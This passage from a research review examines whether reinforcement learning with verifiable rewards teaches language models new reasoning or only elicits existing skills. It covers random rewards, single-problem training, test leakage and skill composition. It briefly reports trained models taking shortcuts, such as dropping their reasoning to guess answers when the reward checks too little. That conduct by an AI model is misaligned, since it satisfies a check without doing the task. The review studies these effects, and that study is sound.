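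Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give an example with clipping limits 20% above and below a token's old probability. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping corrects it in both directions. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping never pushes it down but still pushes it up if it falls below 0.68. Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model already tends to write.

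When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably increased accuracy or the use of code. But repeated runs without clipping varied widely, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this explanation. They prove bounds on the size of the clipping effect and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. They argue that clipping makes a model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so Qwen's habits and leaked test questions would not fully explain the gains. They tested mainly on MATH500 and included distilled models, which may partly explain why their Llama results differ from the earlier ones. They cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave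 no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so any gain has to come from abilities or memories the model already had. How random rewards produce these gains is still unsettled. Shao and colleagues state in the 2026 revision of their abstract that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

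### Training on a single problem

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on one geometry problem. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same score. In the one-problem run, each update used 128 copies of the problem and eight attempts at each copy.

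Another of their examples, an algebra problem about wind on a sail, did almost as well. To measure how much of the gain came from format, the group also ran a version that rewarded any attempt whose final answer a program could extract, right or wrong. The table gives scores in percent.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
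| None | 36.0 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 17.6 |
| Sail problem, format reward | 65.4 | 31.6 | 8.8 | 29.2 |
| Sail problem, correct-answer reward | 72.8 | 33.5 | 15.4 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, format reward | 65.0 | 29.9 | 8.3 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, correct-answer reward | 73.6 | 33.6 | 17.1 | 35.9 |

With the sail problem, the format reward alone produced 80% of the gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. It did almost as much with the 1,209-problem set, so ordinary RLVR results on this model have the same weakness. On AIME 2024, it accounted for only about a quarter of the gain, but the remaining 6.6 points amount to two problems. Wang and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to report by its test scores, which somewhat inflates all the trained results.

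"Format" here includes avoiding repetition as well as putting the answer in a box. The untrained model got stuck repeating itself in about 40% of its answers, which can prevent it from finishing. A second grading method that ignored boxes gave it nearly the same MATH500 score, so it was not simply writing correct answers outside the box. In the single-problem runs of *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, the same model started at 64.0% and reached 72.0% at best, so most of the difference in the reported gains comes from the starting score.

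Putting a problem and its solution in a model's prompt can work nearly as well as training on the problem. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its average score rose from 22.4% to 37.4%. Training on the problem raised it to 40.2%. This is strong evidence for elicitation, because the prompt changes none of the model's parameters.

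The difficulty of the example mattered mainly when it prevented the model from earning rewards. Of 14 problems that the group tried one at a time, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points. Of the other two, one had a wrong answer key and added 18 points, and one was too hard and added 9. The model almost never earned a reward on either, so their gains probably came from a separate term in the training objective that encourages varied output. That term alone, with no reward, added 27.4 points within 20 updates, but longer training ruined the model.

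The wind speed in the sail problem is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.7. The untrained model gave that answer in 57.8% of its attempts, but it gave the answer key's 12.8 in only 6.3%. Training with a corrected key produced a MATH500 score of 73.4%, compared with 74.8% for the original key, so the starting success rate hardly mattered here. The amount of working the problem required may have mattered more. When the group reduced the problem to calculating the cube root, the average score was 30.0%, barely above the result of the format reward.

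Test scores kept rising long after the model had learned its one training problem. With the geometry problem, the average test score rose 9.9 points between updates 500 and 2,000, although training accuracy was already close to 100%. The loss term that encourages varied outputs caused occasional mistakes, so some groups of sampled answers still gave GRPO a training signal. Late in training, the model's solutions to the training problem mixed correct working with multilingual gibberish, but its test answers stayed readable.

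Outside the Qwen family, the gains were much smaller. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 40.8% to 45.8% on MATH500 but slightly lowered its AIME 2024 score. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised its MATH500 score by only 2.4 points. Shao and colleagues repeated the one-problem method on ten models and found that it often failed on those outside the Qwen family. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves scores in physics, chemistry and biology.

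### Test questions the model has already seen

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorized the benchmarks. They gave each model the first 60% of a question and checked whether it reproduced the rest word for word. The table shows how often it did, in percent.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
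| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen models, the two scored 2.0% and 1.0%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included questions from the older tests. A model may need only a little training to solve a "hard" problem it has memorized, so a higher score on such problems is weak evidence of transfer. Minerva shows almost no sign of leakage, so memorization is unlikely to explain the base model's lead there at large k.

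The group then generated arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions with either 5 or 10 operations and tested it on 300 more of the same length. Exact answers often had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for close ones. If a is the model's answer and b the correct one, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

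with a small constant added to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 4,400 instead of 4,000 would earn 0.45.

With this reward, performance rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve performance, and rewarding inaccuracy quickly ruined it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also benefited only from accurate rewards, but it did not pass the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version.

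Wu and colleagues conclude that random rewards work on Qwen because of leaked questions, not mathematical strength. Their experiment does not fully separate the two, because long arithmetic expressions leave little choice of method, so a model gains less from switching to a better habit than it would on contest problems. New contest problems are a closer comparison, and the small gains that Shao and colleagues found on AIME 2025 fit the leakage explanation. Habit and memory may also overlap, since some of Qwen's completions of MATH500 questions included Python code, as if it had seen the questions together with worked solutions.

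*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in Qwen models that appear to switch them from reasoning to recalling memorized material. However, it treats questions that the model gets wrong before RLVR and right afterwards as leaked, so it partly assumes what it sets out to explain.

### Right answers by shortcuts

Genuine rewards on new problems can still reinforce shortcuts. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two kinds of puzzle, and every puzzle had exactly one best solution. In activity scheduling, the model chooses as many non-overlapping activities as possible. In the longest increasing subsequence task, it deletes as few numbers as possible from a list so that the rest are in rising order. The model reports which items it chose and how many. The basic reward checked only the count, which is easy to guess because no puzzle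 has more than 16 items.

On scheduling, both measures improved. The model's most common count over 256 attempts was right on 68% of test puzzles, up from about 24%, and its most common list of activities was right on 34%, up from 0.4%. The share of puzzles with at least one correct list in 256 attempts rose from 14% to 64%. This would be evidence of generalization, but the base model may not have received credit for some correct solutions because it listed the activities in the wrong order.

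On the number task, the model soon stopped writing out any reasoning. Its counts became more accurate, but its lists did not. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded correct lists instead, its most common list was right on about 40% of puzzles, up from about 8%. The shortcut therefore came at least partly from a reward that checked too little.

A model may produce a correct list without using the method it writes down. The standard way to solve a scheduling puzzle is to sort the activities by finishing time and then take each one that fits. Models trained on correct lists often began with a supposedly sorted list, but sorted all the activities correctly only about 2% of the time.

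Alam and Rastogi also show that simple features of the number lists predict the trained model's counts well (R² between 0.74 and 0.87) but not the base model's (R² about zero). They take this as a sign that the trained model uses shortcuts. But some of the features are good approximations of the correct count, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved the puzzles properly.

One of their experiments used a simple curriculum, rewarding only the sorting step at first and then switching to the count. The model recovered and learned the full task when the switch came after 10 updates, but when it came after 30, the model failed to improve even on the training puzzles. A model trained only on sorting gave the sorted list as its final answer, and a model that always does this would rarely earn the reward for the count. Practice on an easier part of a problem can therefore block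 progress on the whole. The main experiments all used one Qwen model, with additional runs on Llama-3.1-8B.

### Changes in output without changes inside

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for internal changes in OLMo-2-1B, a model from outside the Qwen family. They examined 13 checkpoints from its RLVR training and tested each on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@256, measured on 128 problems, rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a gain of three problems.

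They then planted arithmetic mistakes in correct solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number. At each checkpoint they trained a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity, to tell the altered solutions from the originals. Its score, the probability that it ranks an altered solution above an original (0.5 for guessing), stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no clear trend. A similar probe could tell early checkpoints from late ones with a score of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the intermediate steps.

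The result is consistent with elicitation, since the model's answers improved while its internal signal for mistakes stayed the same. But the evidence is narrow. The first checkpoint had already had 200 updates, so the comparison misses any earlier change. The 3.3-point gain may also be too small to require much internal change, and a model could learn a new method without improving its internal signal for arithmetic mistakes.

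### Controls for an easy-to-hard claim

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including runs with uninformative rewards. For a claim that training on easy problems improves performance on hard ones, four controls would rule out most of the alternative explanations above:

- **A random-reward run** on the same easy problems, with the same number of updates and several repeats. In the AIME 2024 results of Shao and colleagues, only about 5 of the 15 points gained depended on rewarding correct answers.
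- **A format-only run**, which rewards any readable final answer. It measures how much of the gain comes from finishing and presenting answers properly. Testing the untrained model with a good prompt and a few worked examples serves a similar purpose at less cost.
- **Test problems newer than the model**, or ones that a program generates. The experiments on multiplication and on generated puzzles largely meet this condition, while those that test Qwen models on MATH500 or AIME 2024 do not.
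- **More than one model family.** The E2H experiments and those of Mordig and colleagues included Llama models. The multiplication experiments used only Qwen.

These problems affect comparisons between two training sets less, because both runs start from the same model, with the same existing behaviors and memorized material. But such comparisons can still mislead. Easy problems give a weak model more rewarded attempts early in training, so it may learn to finish and format its answers sooner. Training on an easy set could then produce a higher score on a difficult test than training on a hard set, even if neither taught the model any mathematics.

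## Tests in which the base model's prior knowledge is known or measured

Random rewards and fresh test questions can show that a gain did not come from what the training problems taught, but they can't show what the model knew beforehand. Developers pretrain models on enormous collections of web text and mostly keep the details private. If such a model solves a harder problem after RLVR, it may have learned the method during RLVR, or the method may have been in a worked solution in its pretraining data. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by pretraining a small model from scratch on data they wrote themselves. They can also measure how well a model handles each kind of problem before RLVR and see how much the results depend on that.

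### Word problems with a counted number of steps

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) built their own pretraining data for *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. A program generates a network of quantities linked by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, then turns it into a word problem about a zoo, a group of schools or a film festival. One problem relates the numbers of different kinds of school in three cities and asks how many public high schools one city has. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty.

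The group pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of these problems, all with 2 to 10 operations. With 128 attempts per problem, the model could solve nearly all problems in that range, some with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. The group then trained separate copies with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems with 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

A solution counted as correct in testing only if every step was right. A program extracted each intermediate quantity from the model's answer and checked both its value and which quantities it depended on, so a correct final answer reached by luck did not count. A high pass@k score is therefore better evidence of reasoning ability here than in contest mathematics.

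On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RLVR raised pass@1 but not pass@128 with every training set, as elicitation predicts. On longer problems, results depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both on new problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were longer than any in the pretraining or RLVR data.

The model made little progress when trained on the easiest problems (7–10 operations) or the hardest (17–20). Its reward levelled off early on both sets, but climbed substantially with 9–12 and 11–14 operations. The hardest set probably produced almost only zero-advantage groups, and the easiest lay inside the pretrained range, where the model had little left to gain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLVR extends what a model can do only if pretraining left room for improvement and the training problems are at the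 edge of the model's competence. Huang and colleagues' theory of learning on long chains is one explanation of why training works best there.

On problems longer than those in pretraining, the largest gain in pass@128 was 42 points. The gain on problems with 15–20 operations was probably smaller. A follow-up experiment kept the RLVR problems at 11–14 operations and varied how many of the longest problems (8–10 operations) the model saw in pretraining. The largest gain on problems with 15–20 operations was a little over 22 points, when the 8–10 operation problems made up 20% of pretraining. A model that had seen almost none of those problems in pretraining improved less. So did a model that had seen many, because its base version was already better.

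Greater reliability at each step could explain some of this. If the base model solves 95% of ten-operation problems within 128 attempts, and those problems are all equally hard, it must get each operation right at least 69% of the time. At that rate, it would solve about 36% of 15-operation problems and 7% of 20-operation problems within 128 attempts. It actually solved almost none, so it must have become less reliable per step once problems grew longer than those in pretraining. RLVR on slightly longer problems partly restored this reliability, including at lengths the model had never practised. That meets this report's definition of generalization for a budget of 128 attempts, although the model still uses the same four operations. A test with many thousands of attempts would have made the result more secure, and sampling a 100-million-parameter model takes little compute.

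Zhang and colleagues argue that their result reconciles the opposing findings about RLVR. They think Yue and colleagues saw no gain in coverage because pretraining already covers standard mathematics and programming tests well. This is plausible for MATH500, where the base model's coverage was already close to complete. It fits the Omni-MATH experiment less well, because the base model failed every attempt at about 31% of the test problems, and training on problems of the same kind still did not raise coverage. Those training problems were not selected to sit at the edge of the model's competence, so the second condition may not have been met. Nobody can check the first condition for Qwen without its pretraining data.

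The group also compared RLVR with mid-training, which here meant more supervised training on the same 11–14-operation range, using equal compute. Using most of the compute for mid-training and a fifth for RLVR gave the best pass@1 on problems with 11–14 operations. For 15–20 operations, it was better to use most of the compute for RLVR, and a combination beat RLVR alone by 10.8 points. With more compute, however, RLVR alone reached the highest pass@128 on these longest problems. Mid-training seems to help most at the lengths it covers, while RLVR seems to help the model solve longer problems. Adding a reward for correct intermediate steps raised pass@1 on the longest problems by another 4 to 5 points.

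### The same arithmetic in an unfamiliar setting

Zhang and colleagues also tested transfer to a new setting, asking whether a model that could do long calculations about zoos could learn to do them about schools. They pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations and school problems with only two, varying the proportion of school problems. They then trained the models with RLVR on an equal mix of zoo and school problems, both with 2 to 20 operations.

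RLVR taught the model to solve school problems, even those with 20 operations, when they made up 1% of the pretraining data, but failed when they made up 0.1% or none. In the 1% case, pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The school problems in pretraining were all very simple, so the model had to transfer long chains of reasoning from the zoo problems. Its correct solutions to the longer school problems also had structures less like those in the zoo data, which is evidence against plain copying.

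Calling this result "transfer" could mislead, because half of the RLVR problems were about schools. When the group kept the 1% in pretraining but reduced the share of school problems in RLVR to 1% or none, the model stayed good at zoo problems but hardly improved at school problems. Raising that share to 10% lifted pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points. To improve at school problems, the model needed some basic familiarity with that setting and then some practice in it.

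In another experiment, school problems made up only 0.1% of pretraining but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. RLVR on zoo problems alone then produced substantial gains on school problems, so 1% is not a general threshold. A small number of varied examples helped more than the same number of trivial ones. Even so, 0.1% of 10 billion tokens is about 10 million tokens, far more text than a person would need to get used to the change of setting.

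### *Echo Chamber*: one format crowds out the others

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, used more realistic data, at some cost in control. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on public mathematical text and code, plus different mixtures of three large sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has 12.3 million grade-school problems with solutions written as Python functions.
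- OpenMathInstruct1 has 1.8 million solutions, based on GSM8K and MATH problems, that use a different style of code.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has 14 million solutions, based on the same two sources, in ordinary language.

Each set has a recognisable format, so the researchers could tell which part of pretraining an answer resembled. They then trained the models on GSM8K questions, rewarding correct answers. Most runs used PPO, which uses a second network to score attempts. GRPO, which compares attempts within a group, gave similar results but was less stable.

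A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM-style code within the first pass over the questions. Accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Pass@64 on GSM8K declined slightly by the end, which is consistent with the model giving up alternative approaches. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some answers in ordinary language and kept pass@64 stable, and pass@1 was about the same as with the weaker penalty.

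During training, models usually, but not always, settled on the format that had been most accurate. One small model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and ended up writing nearly all of them in the TinyGSM style. A model pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 started with a similar split but shifted towards the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though its TinyGSM-style answers were more accurate, and its overall accuracy fell. Shao and colleagues had seen Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more code under RLVR and could only guess at the cause, whereas here the habit can be traced to the pretraining data.

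This looks like elicitation, but the training also improved results on harder problems. The table shows the percentage of MATH500 problems that four of the 1-billion-parameter models solved in one attempt. The comparison with MATH training covers only some of the models.

| Solved problems in pretraining | Before | After training on GSM8K | After training on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 4.8 | 9.6 | Not run |
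| TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 8.6 | 12.6 | Not run |
| TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 | 33.4 | 43.6 | 39.8 |
| All three sets | 33.4 | 43.8 | 39.2 |

Zhao and colleagues found that training on grade-school questions from GSM8K raised MATH500 scores by about 10 points in the two stronger models, more than training on MATH itself did. Yadav and colleagues found the same ordering with a 1.5B Qwen model. In both cases, the easier questions may have helped more simply because they produced more rewarded attempts. Zhao and colleagues also trained on MATH with the settings they had used for GSM8K, which may have put MATH at a disadvantage.

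In the table, the models that gained 10 points had seen millions of solutions to MATH-like problems in pretraining, while the model that had seen only TinyGSM gained less than 5. Training on GSM8K therefore seems to have helped the models use what they already knew about harder mathematics. When GPT-4.5 classified the mistakes that training had corrected, most were misread questions or faulty algebra and logic, not arithmetic slips, so the improvement went beyond format.

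Results on AIME are harder to fit into that account. On the full set of problems from 1983 to 2024, training on GSM8K raised pass@64 from 25.1% to 38.2% for the model with all three sets, even though GSM8K is far easier. Many of the older AIME problems may overlap with MATH, and so with the pretraining data. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the model with TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct2 went from solving none in 64 attempts to solving 17. That gain may be overstated, because the paper elsewhere gives a starting score of 10%, or nine problems, for the same model on the same test before reinforcement learning. Random guessing would solve about 6% of AIME problems in 64 attempts, so a score of zero suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer. Learning to finish its answers could account for part of the rise in coverage. A budget of 64 attempts is also small for a model that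 solves about 2.5% of AIME problems at the first try.

### Causal questions at three model sizes

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, an ICLR 2026 paper, worked with ordinary Qwen2.5-Instruct models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters. They could not know what the models had read, so they measured what each could do before training. Every problem describes ten yes-or-no variables, the arrows that show which influence which, and all the relevant probabilities. There are three types of question:

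- Association questions ask how likely one variable is to be true, given that someone observed the value of another.
- Intervention questions ask how likely it is if someone sets the other variable to a chosen value.
- Counterfactual questions ask how likely it would have been under a different setting, given what someone actually observed.

Intervention questions are the easiest of the three types here because the model receives all the probabilities. Association questions require reasoning backwards from an observation, and counterfactual questions require both kinds of reasoning. Questions also get harder as more variables affect the answer. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 questions of a single type and tested it on all three. An answer counted as correct only if the probabilities matched to about two decimal places.

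The table shows percentage accuracy on a question type the model had not practised, for the questions with the largest number of relevant variables. The comparison is supervised fine-tuning on the correct final probabilities, without working.

| Model | Intervention: before | After RLVR on association | After fine-tuning on association | Association: before | After RLVR on intervention | After fine-tuning on intervention |
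|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 4.3 | 6.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 | 17.1 | 24.1 |
| 7B | 14.4 | 46.7 | 21.6 | 7.1 | 34.0 | 29.1 |
| 32B | 44.6 | 77.8 | 27.4 | 24.9 | 46.4 | 35.3 |

RLVR transferred better than fine-tuning from 7B upwards. It transferred worse at 3B, and the written answers suggest this is because the model skipped the working more often. Before training, the 3B model usually tried to work through the probabilities but usually got them wrong. After RLVR on intervention questions, it skipped the working in 80% of sampled answers, up from 36%, and often just stated a number. This gave correct answers to many simple questions but few hard ones. The 7B model instead used a reliable method more often after RLVR. On large intervention questions, it eliminated variables one or two at a time in 98% of answers, up from 40%. The base model could already use this method, so this part of the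 gain is elicitation.

Transfer was also stronger from the harder question type to the easier one. On questions where the observation or intervention affects the answer, RLVR on association questions, the harder type, gave the 7B model 93% of the improvement on intervention questions that direct training would have given. RLVR on intervention questions gave it 54% of the corresponding improvement on association questions. When Lu and colleagues instead fine-tuned this model on its own correct solutions to intervention questions, including the reasoning, it scored 42.1% on association questions. This was slightly above the 39.7% from RLVR, although RLVR still did better on the largest problems. In the easy-to-hard direction, therefore, most of the advantage over answer-only fine-tuning came from training on written reasoning, and little came from reinforcement learning itself.

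Every model did poorly on counterfactual questions. Even training directly on them raised the 7B model's score only from 7.3% to 13.6%. The standard method copies the network to represent the hypothetical world and links the copy to the original. The researchers saw no model attempt this in the answers they read, before or after training, and explaining the method in the prompt did not help. This resembles the zoo-and-school result, since RLVR had no correct attempts at the method to reinforce.

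All the models trained on a mixture of small and large problems, so the study tests transfer between question types. It does not show whether training on small problems alone would transfer to larger ones.

### What carries over from small models

The causal results changed between 3B and 7B, so findings at one model size may not hold at another. *Echo Chamber* reports a similar effect of size. At both sizes compared, one format crowded out the rest, but the format differed despite identical pretraining data. The 150-million-parameter model converged on TinyGSM-style code, while the 1-billion-parameter model converged on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format at the start.

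Similarly, the specific numbers from the experiments by Zhang and colleagues probably don't carry over to models trained on the web, because they come from a tiny model with a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens that was trained only on arithmetic word problems. Web text covers schools, zoos and nearly every other everyday setting many times, so a true 0% case, where the setting is absent from the training data, must be rare outside invented languages and private data. The advice to train at the edge of competence is more likely to carry over, because it refers to the model's own success rate. It also agrees with much of the evidence from contest mathematics, where medium problems or solvable hard ones tended to work best.

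Two studies from July 2026 tested more directly whether findings from small models hold for larger ones. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games and then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. A model's error at predicting its pretraining data was a good predictor of how well it played after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pretraining also improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter mathematics model showed the same pattern. These results support using small models to study how pretraining affects RLVR, at least up to 1 billion parameters, but they provide little evidence about transfer from easy problems to hard ones.

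In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right symbol. They graded difficulty by how far the ordinary step-by-step solution exceeded a limit of 256 tokens, and used the three easiest of five levels for RLVR. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to merge several rewrites into one valid step, which never appeared as a single step in its pretraining data.

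Because the researchers knew every rule, they could check that these shortcuts were valid and new. The token limit makes the result less striking, since the base model might have solved some of the same problems slowly with more tokens. But using the shortcuts is still a change of method, which greater reliability on the old steps would not produce. Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the main experiment on simplifying logic circuits with Qwen3-4B, a model pretrained on ordinary data. After GRPO, it found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before training.

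That makes it less likely that the gains in controlled experiments occur only in toy models. But logic circuits, symbol strings and generated word problems all have a small set of rules and get harder mainly by getting longer. Pretraining can cover all the basic steps of such a task, so RLVR only has to extend or combine them. Nobody can list the basic steps of an olympiad problem in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a base model has the kind of prior knowledge that was necessary in these experiments.

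## Combining learned skills into harder problems

A model may be able to do every basic step of a hard problem and still fail to combine them. The strongest argument for generalization is that if a model can learn to combine skills it already has, then training on problems that combine a few of them could enable it to solve problems that combine more, which it couldn't solve before.

### Invented functions, alone and in pairs

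Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with 25 functions that change a string of characters. The functions have meaningless names, so a model cannot guess what they do. For example, func_16 deletes adjacent repeated characters and func_15 puts double angle brackets around each character. Applying func_16 to `aab` gives `ab`, and applying func_15 to that gives `<<a>><<b>>`. In the opposite order, the result is `<a><a><b>`, because the brackets separate the two a's and func_16 then deletes the repeated brackets. To get the right answer, the model has to apply the inner function first and use its output as the input to the outer function.

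The group first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions. The model solved problems with the function definitions in the prompt, and the group then used supervised fine-tuning on its correct solutions, with the definitions removed, so that it learned the functions by name. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the names, and the group trained separate copies of the model on either single functions or pairs. The test problems combined functions that the model had never combined in training. The table shows accuracy by composition depth.

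| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | About 15% |

Before the second stage, the model solved 5% or less of the three-function problems and about 1% of the four-function ones. Reinforcement learning on two-function problems therefore transferred to problems with more functions than the model had trained on.

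Greater reliability at each step does not explain this gain, though it explains many of the gains on longer problems in other experiments. The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. If its errors were independent, it should have solved 81% of pairs and 73% of triples, but it solved far fewer. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the failures on three-function problems. The models without reinforcement learning on pairs ignored the combination altogether in more than half of their failures, and misread how the functions fitted together in over 35%. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the combination, and its most common mistake was getting a single function wrong.

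The pass@k results also differ from those of Yue and colleagues, whose base models caught up as the number of attempts grew. On five-function problems, the model trained on single functions and pairs led its base model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with roughly a thousand. With 256 problems at each depth, the 25-point lead is about 64 problems, far too many to attribute to chance. This result meets the definition of generalization used here for a budget of about a thousand attempts. On one- and two-function problems, the gap shrank as attempts increased, as it had for Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier tests found no new skills because the base models could already solve most of the problems.

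It is unclear how new the skill was. Llama's pretraining data surely included a great deal of code with nested functions. The first stage then trained the model on about 116,000 solutions that each used a single function. This may have taught it to expect only one function, in which case reinforcement learning on pairs partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions in the prompt, would show how well it could combine them before either stage of training.

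The skill also transferred to Countdown number puzzles. The group taught a model the basics of both tasks by supervised fine-tuning, then used reinforcement learning only on the string functions. Accuracy on three-number puzzles was 17% without this training, about 20% after training on single functions, and 35% after training on single functions and pairs. On four-number puzzles, the model trained on pairs reached about 6%, while the others stayed near zero. A model that had practised string combinations but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

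These scores are modest compared with the 41% that a much smaller E2H model reached on five-number puzzles after training on Countdown itself. The model may also have transferred something more general than the ability to combine skills, such as a habit of working through every part of a problem before answering. The single-function run only partly controls for this, because training on single functions does little to encourage that habit.

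### Greater depth and a new method

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) reached a much less hopeful conclusion about mathematics. They wrote 40 problem generators to test three kinds of transfer: to more complex problems of the same type, to problems that combine two separately practised skills, and to problems for which the practised method no longer works. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems for each test.

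A problem can be hard because it takes many steps or because it requires a new method. Suppose a model picks a suitable method with probability q and then gets each of L steps right with probability p. It solves the problem with probability q × p^L. Practice that raises p can make problems with a large L solvable. But if the model picks a suitable method only once in 10,000 attempts, it will still solve the problem only once in 10,000 attempts even if it gets every step right.

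In one *OMEGA* problem, the test requires a different method from training. In training, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do case by case. In the test, it counts the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Listing cases is impractical for a general n, but the model can instead start with the 3ⁿ words possible with unlimited letters and subtract the three that repeat a single letter n times, which gives 3ⁿ − 3. This solution has fewer steps than the training solution, so practice with long calculations would not help the model find it.

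On problems that needed a new method, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings after training. In one setting, finding the rank of a matrix, the base model had done unusually well on the test problems, and training lowered its accuracy. Practice on a familiar method may have made the model less likely to try another.

Training on the two lowest complexity levels improved results on the third, but the gains varied widely by task. Accuracy on harder logic-grid puzzles rose by 53 percentage points. Accuracy on finding the greatest common divisor of two integers rose only from 6% to 10%, and at the fifth level it stayed at 3% even after training on levels one to four.

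The combination tests gave the most direct evidence against Yuan and colleagues' position. After training, the model often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed one skill, but in almost every setting it failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues reply that *OMEGA* trained only on separate skills, which gave the model no incentive to learn to combine them. Their own training run on single functions failed in the same way.

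The *OMEGA* combinations are also harder to form than nested functions. In one setting, the model practises finding greatest common divisors of integers and real roots of polynomials. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, such as

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The answer is x² + 1, which has no real roots. A model that only compared the polynomials' real roots would wrongly find no common factor. The solution requires recognizing that polynomials have common factors much as integers do, an idea that neither kind of training problem contains. Sun and colleagues deliberately excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. Their combination tests therefore fall between tests of greater depth and tests that require a new method.

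### When no combined examples come first

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that reinforcement learning could fail to teach even simple chaining. Its problems use the numbers 0 to 10 under random names, with arithmetic that wraps around after 10. In a two-part problem, the model might first have to solve 5x = 5, which gives x = 1, and then use that answer to solve x + y = 1, which gives y = 0.

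Krishnamurthy and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions, then applied GRPO to problems with three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought large gains on these longer problems when the worked solutions had included two-part problems, but none when they had included only single-part problems, even though the model had learned each kind of part. They conclude that reinforcement learning can extend an existing ability to combine skills but does not create one, and they note that this is in tension with the string-function results.

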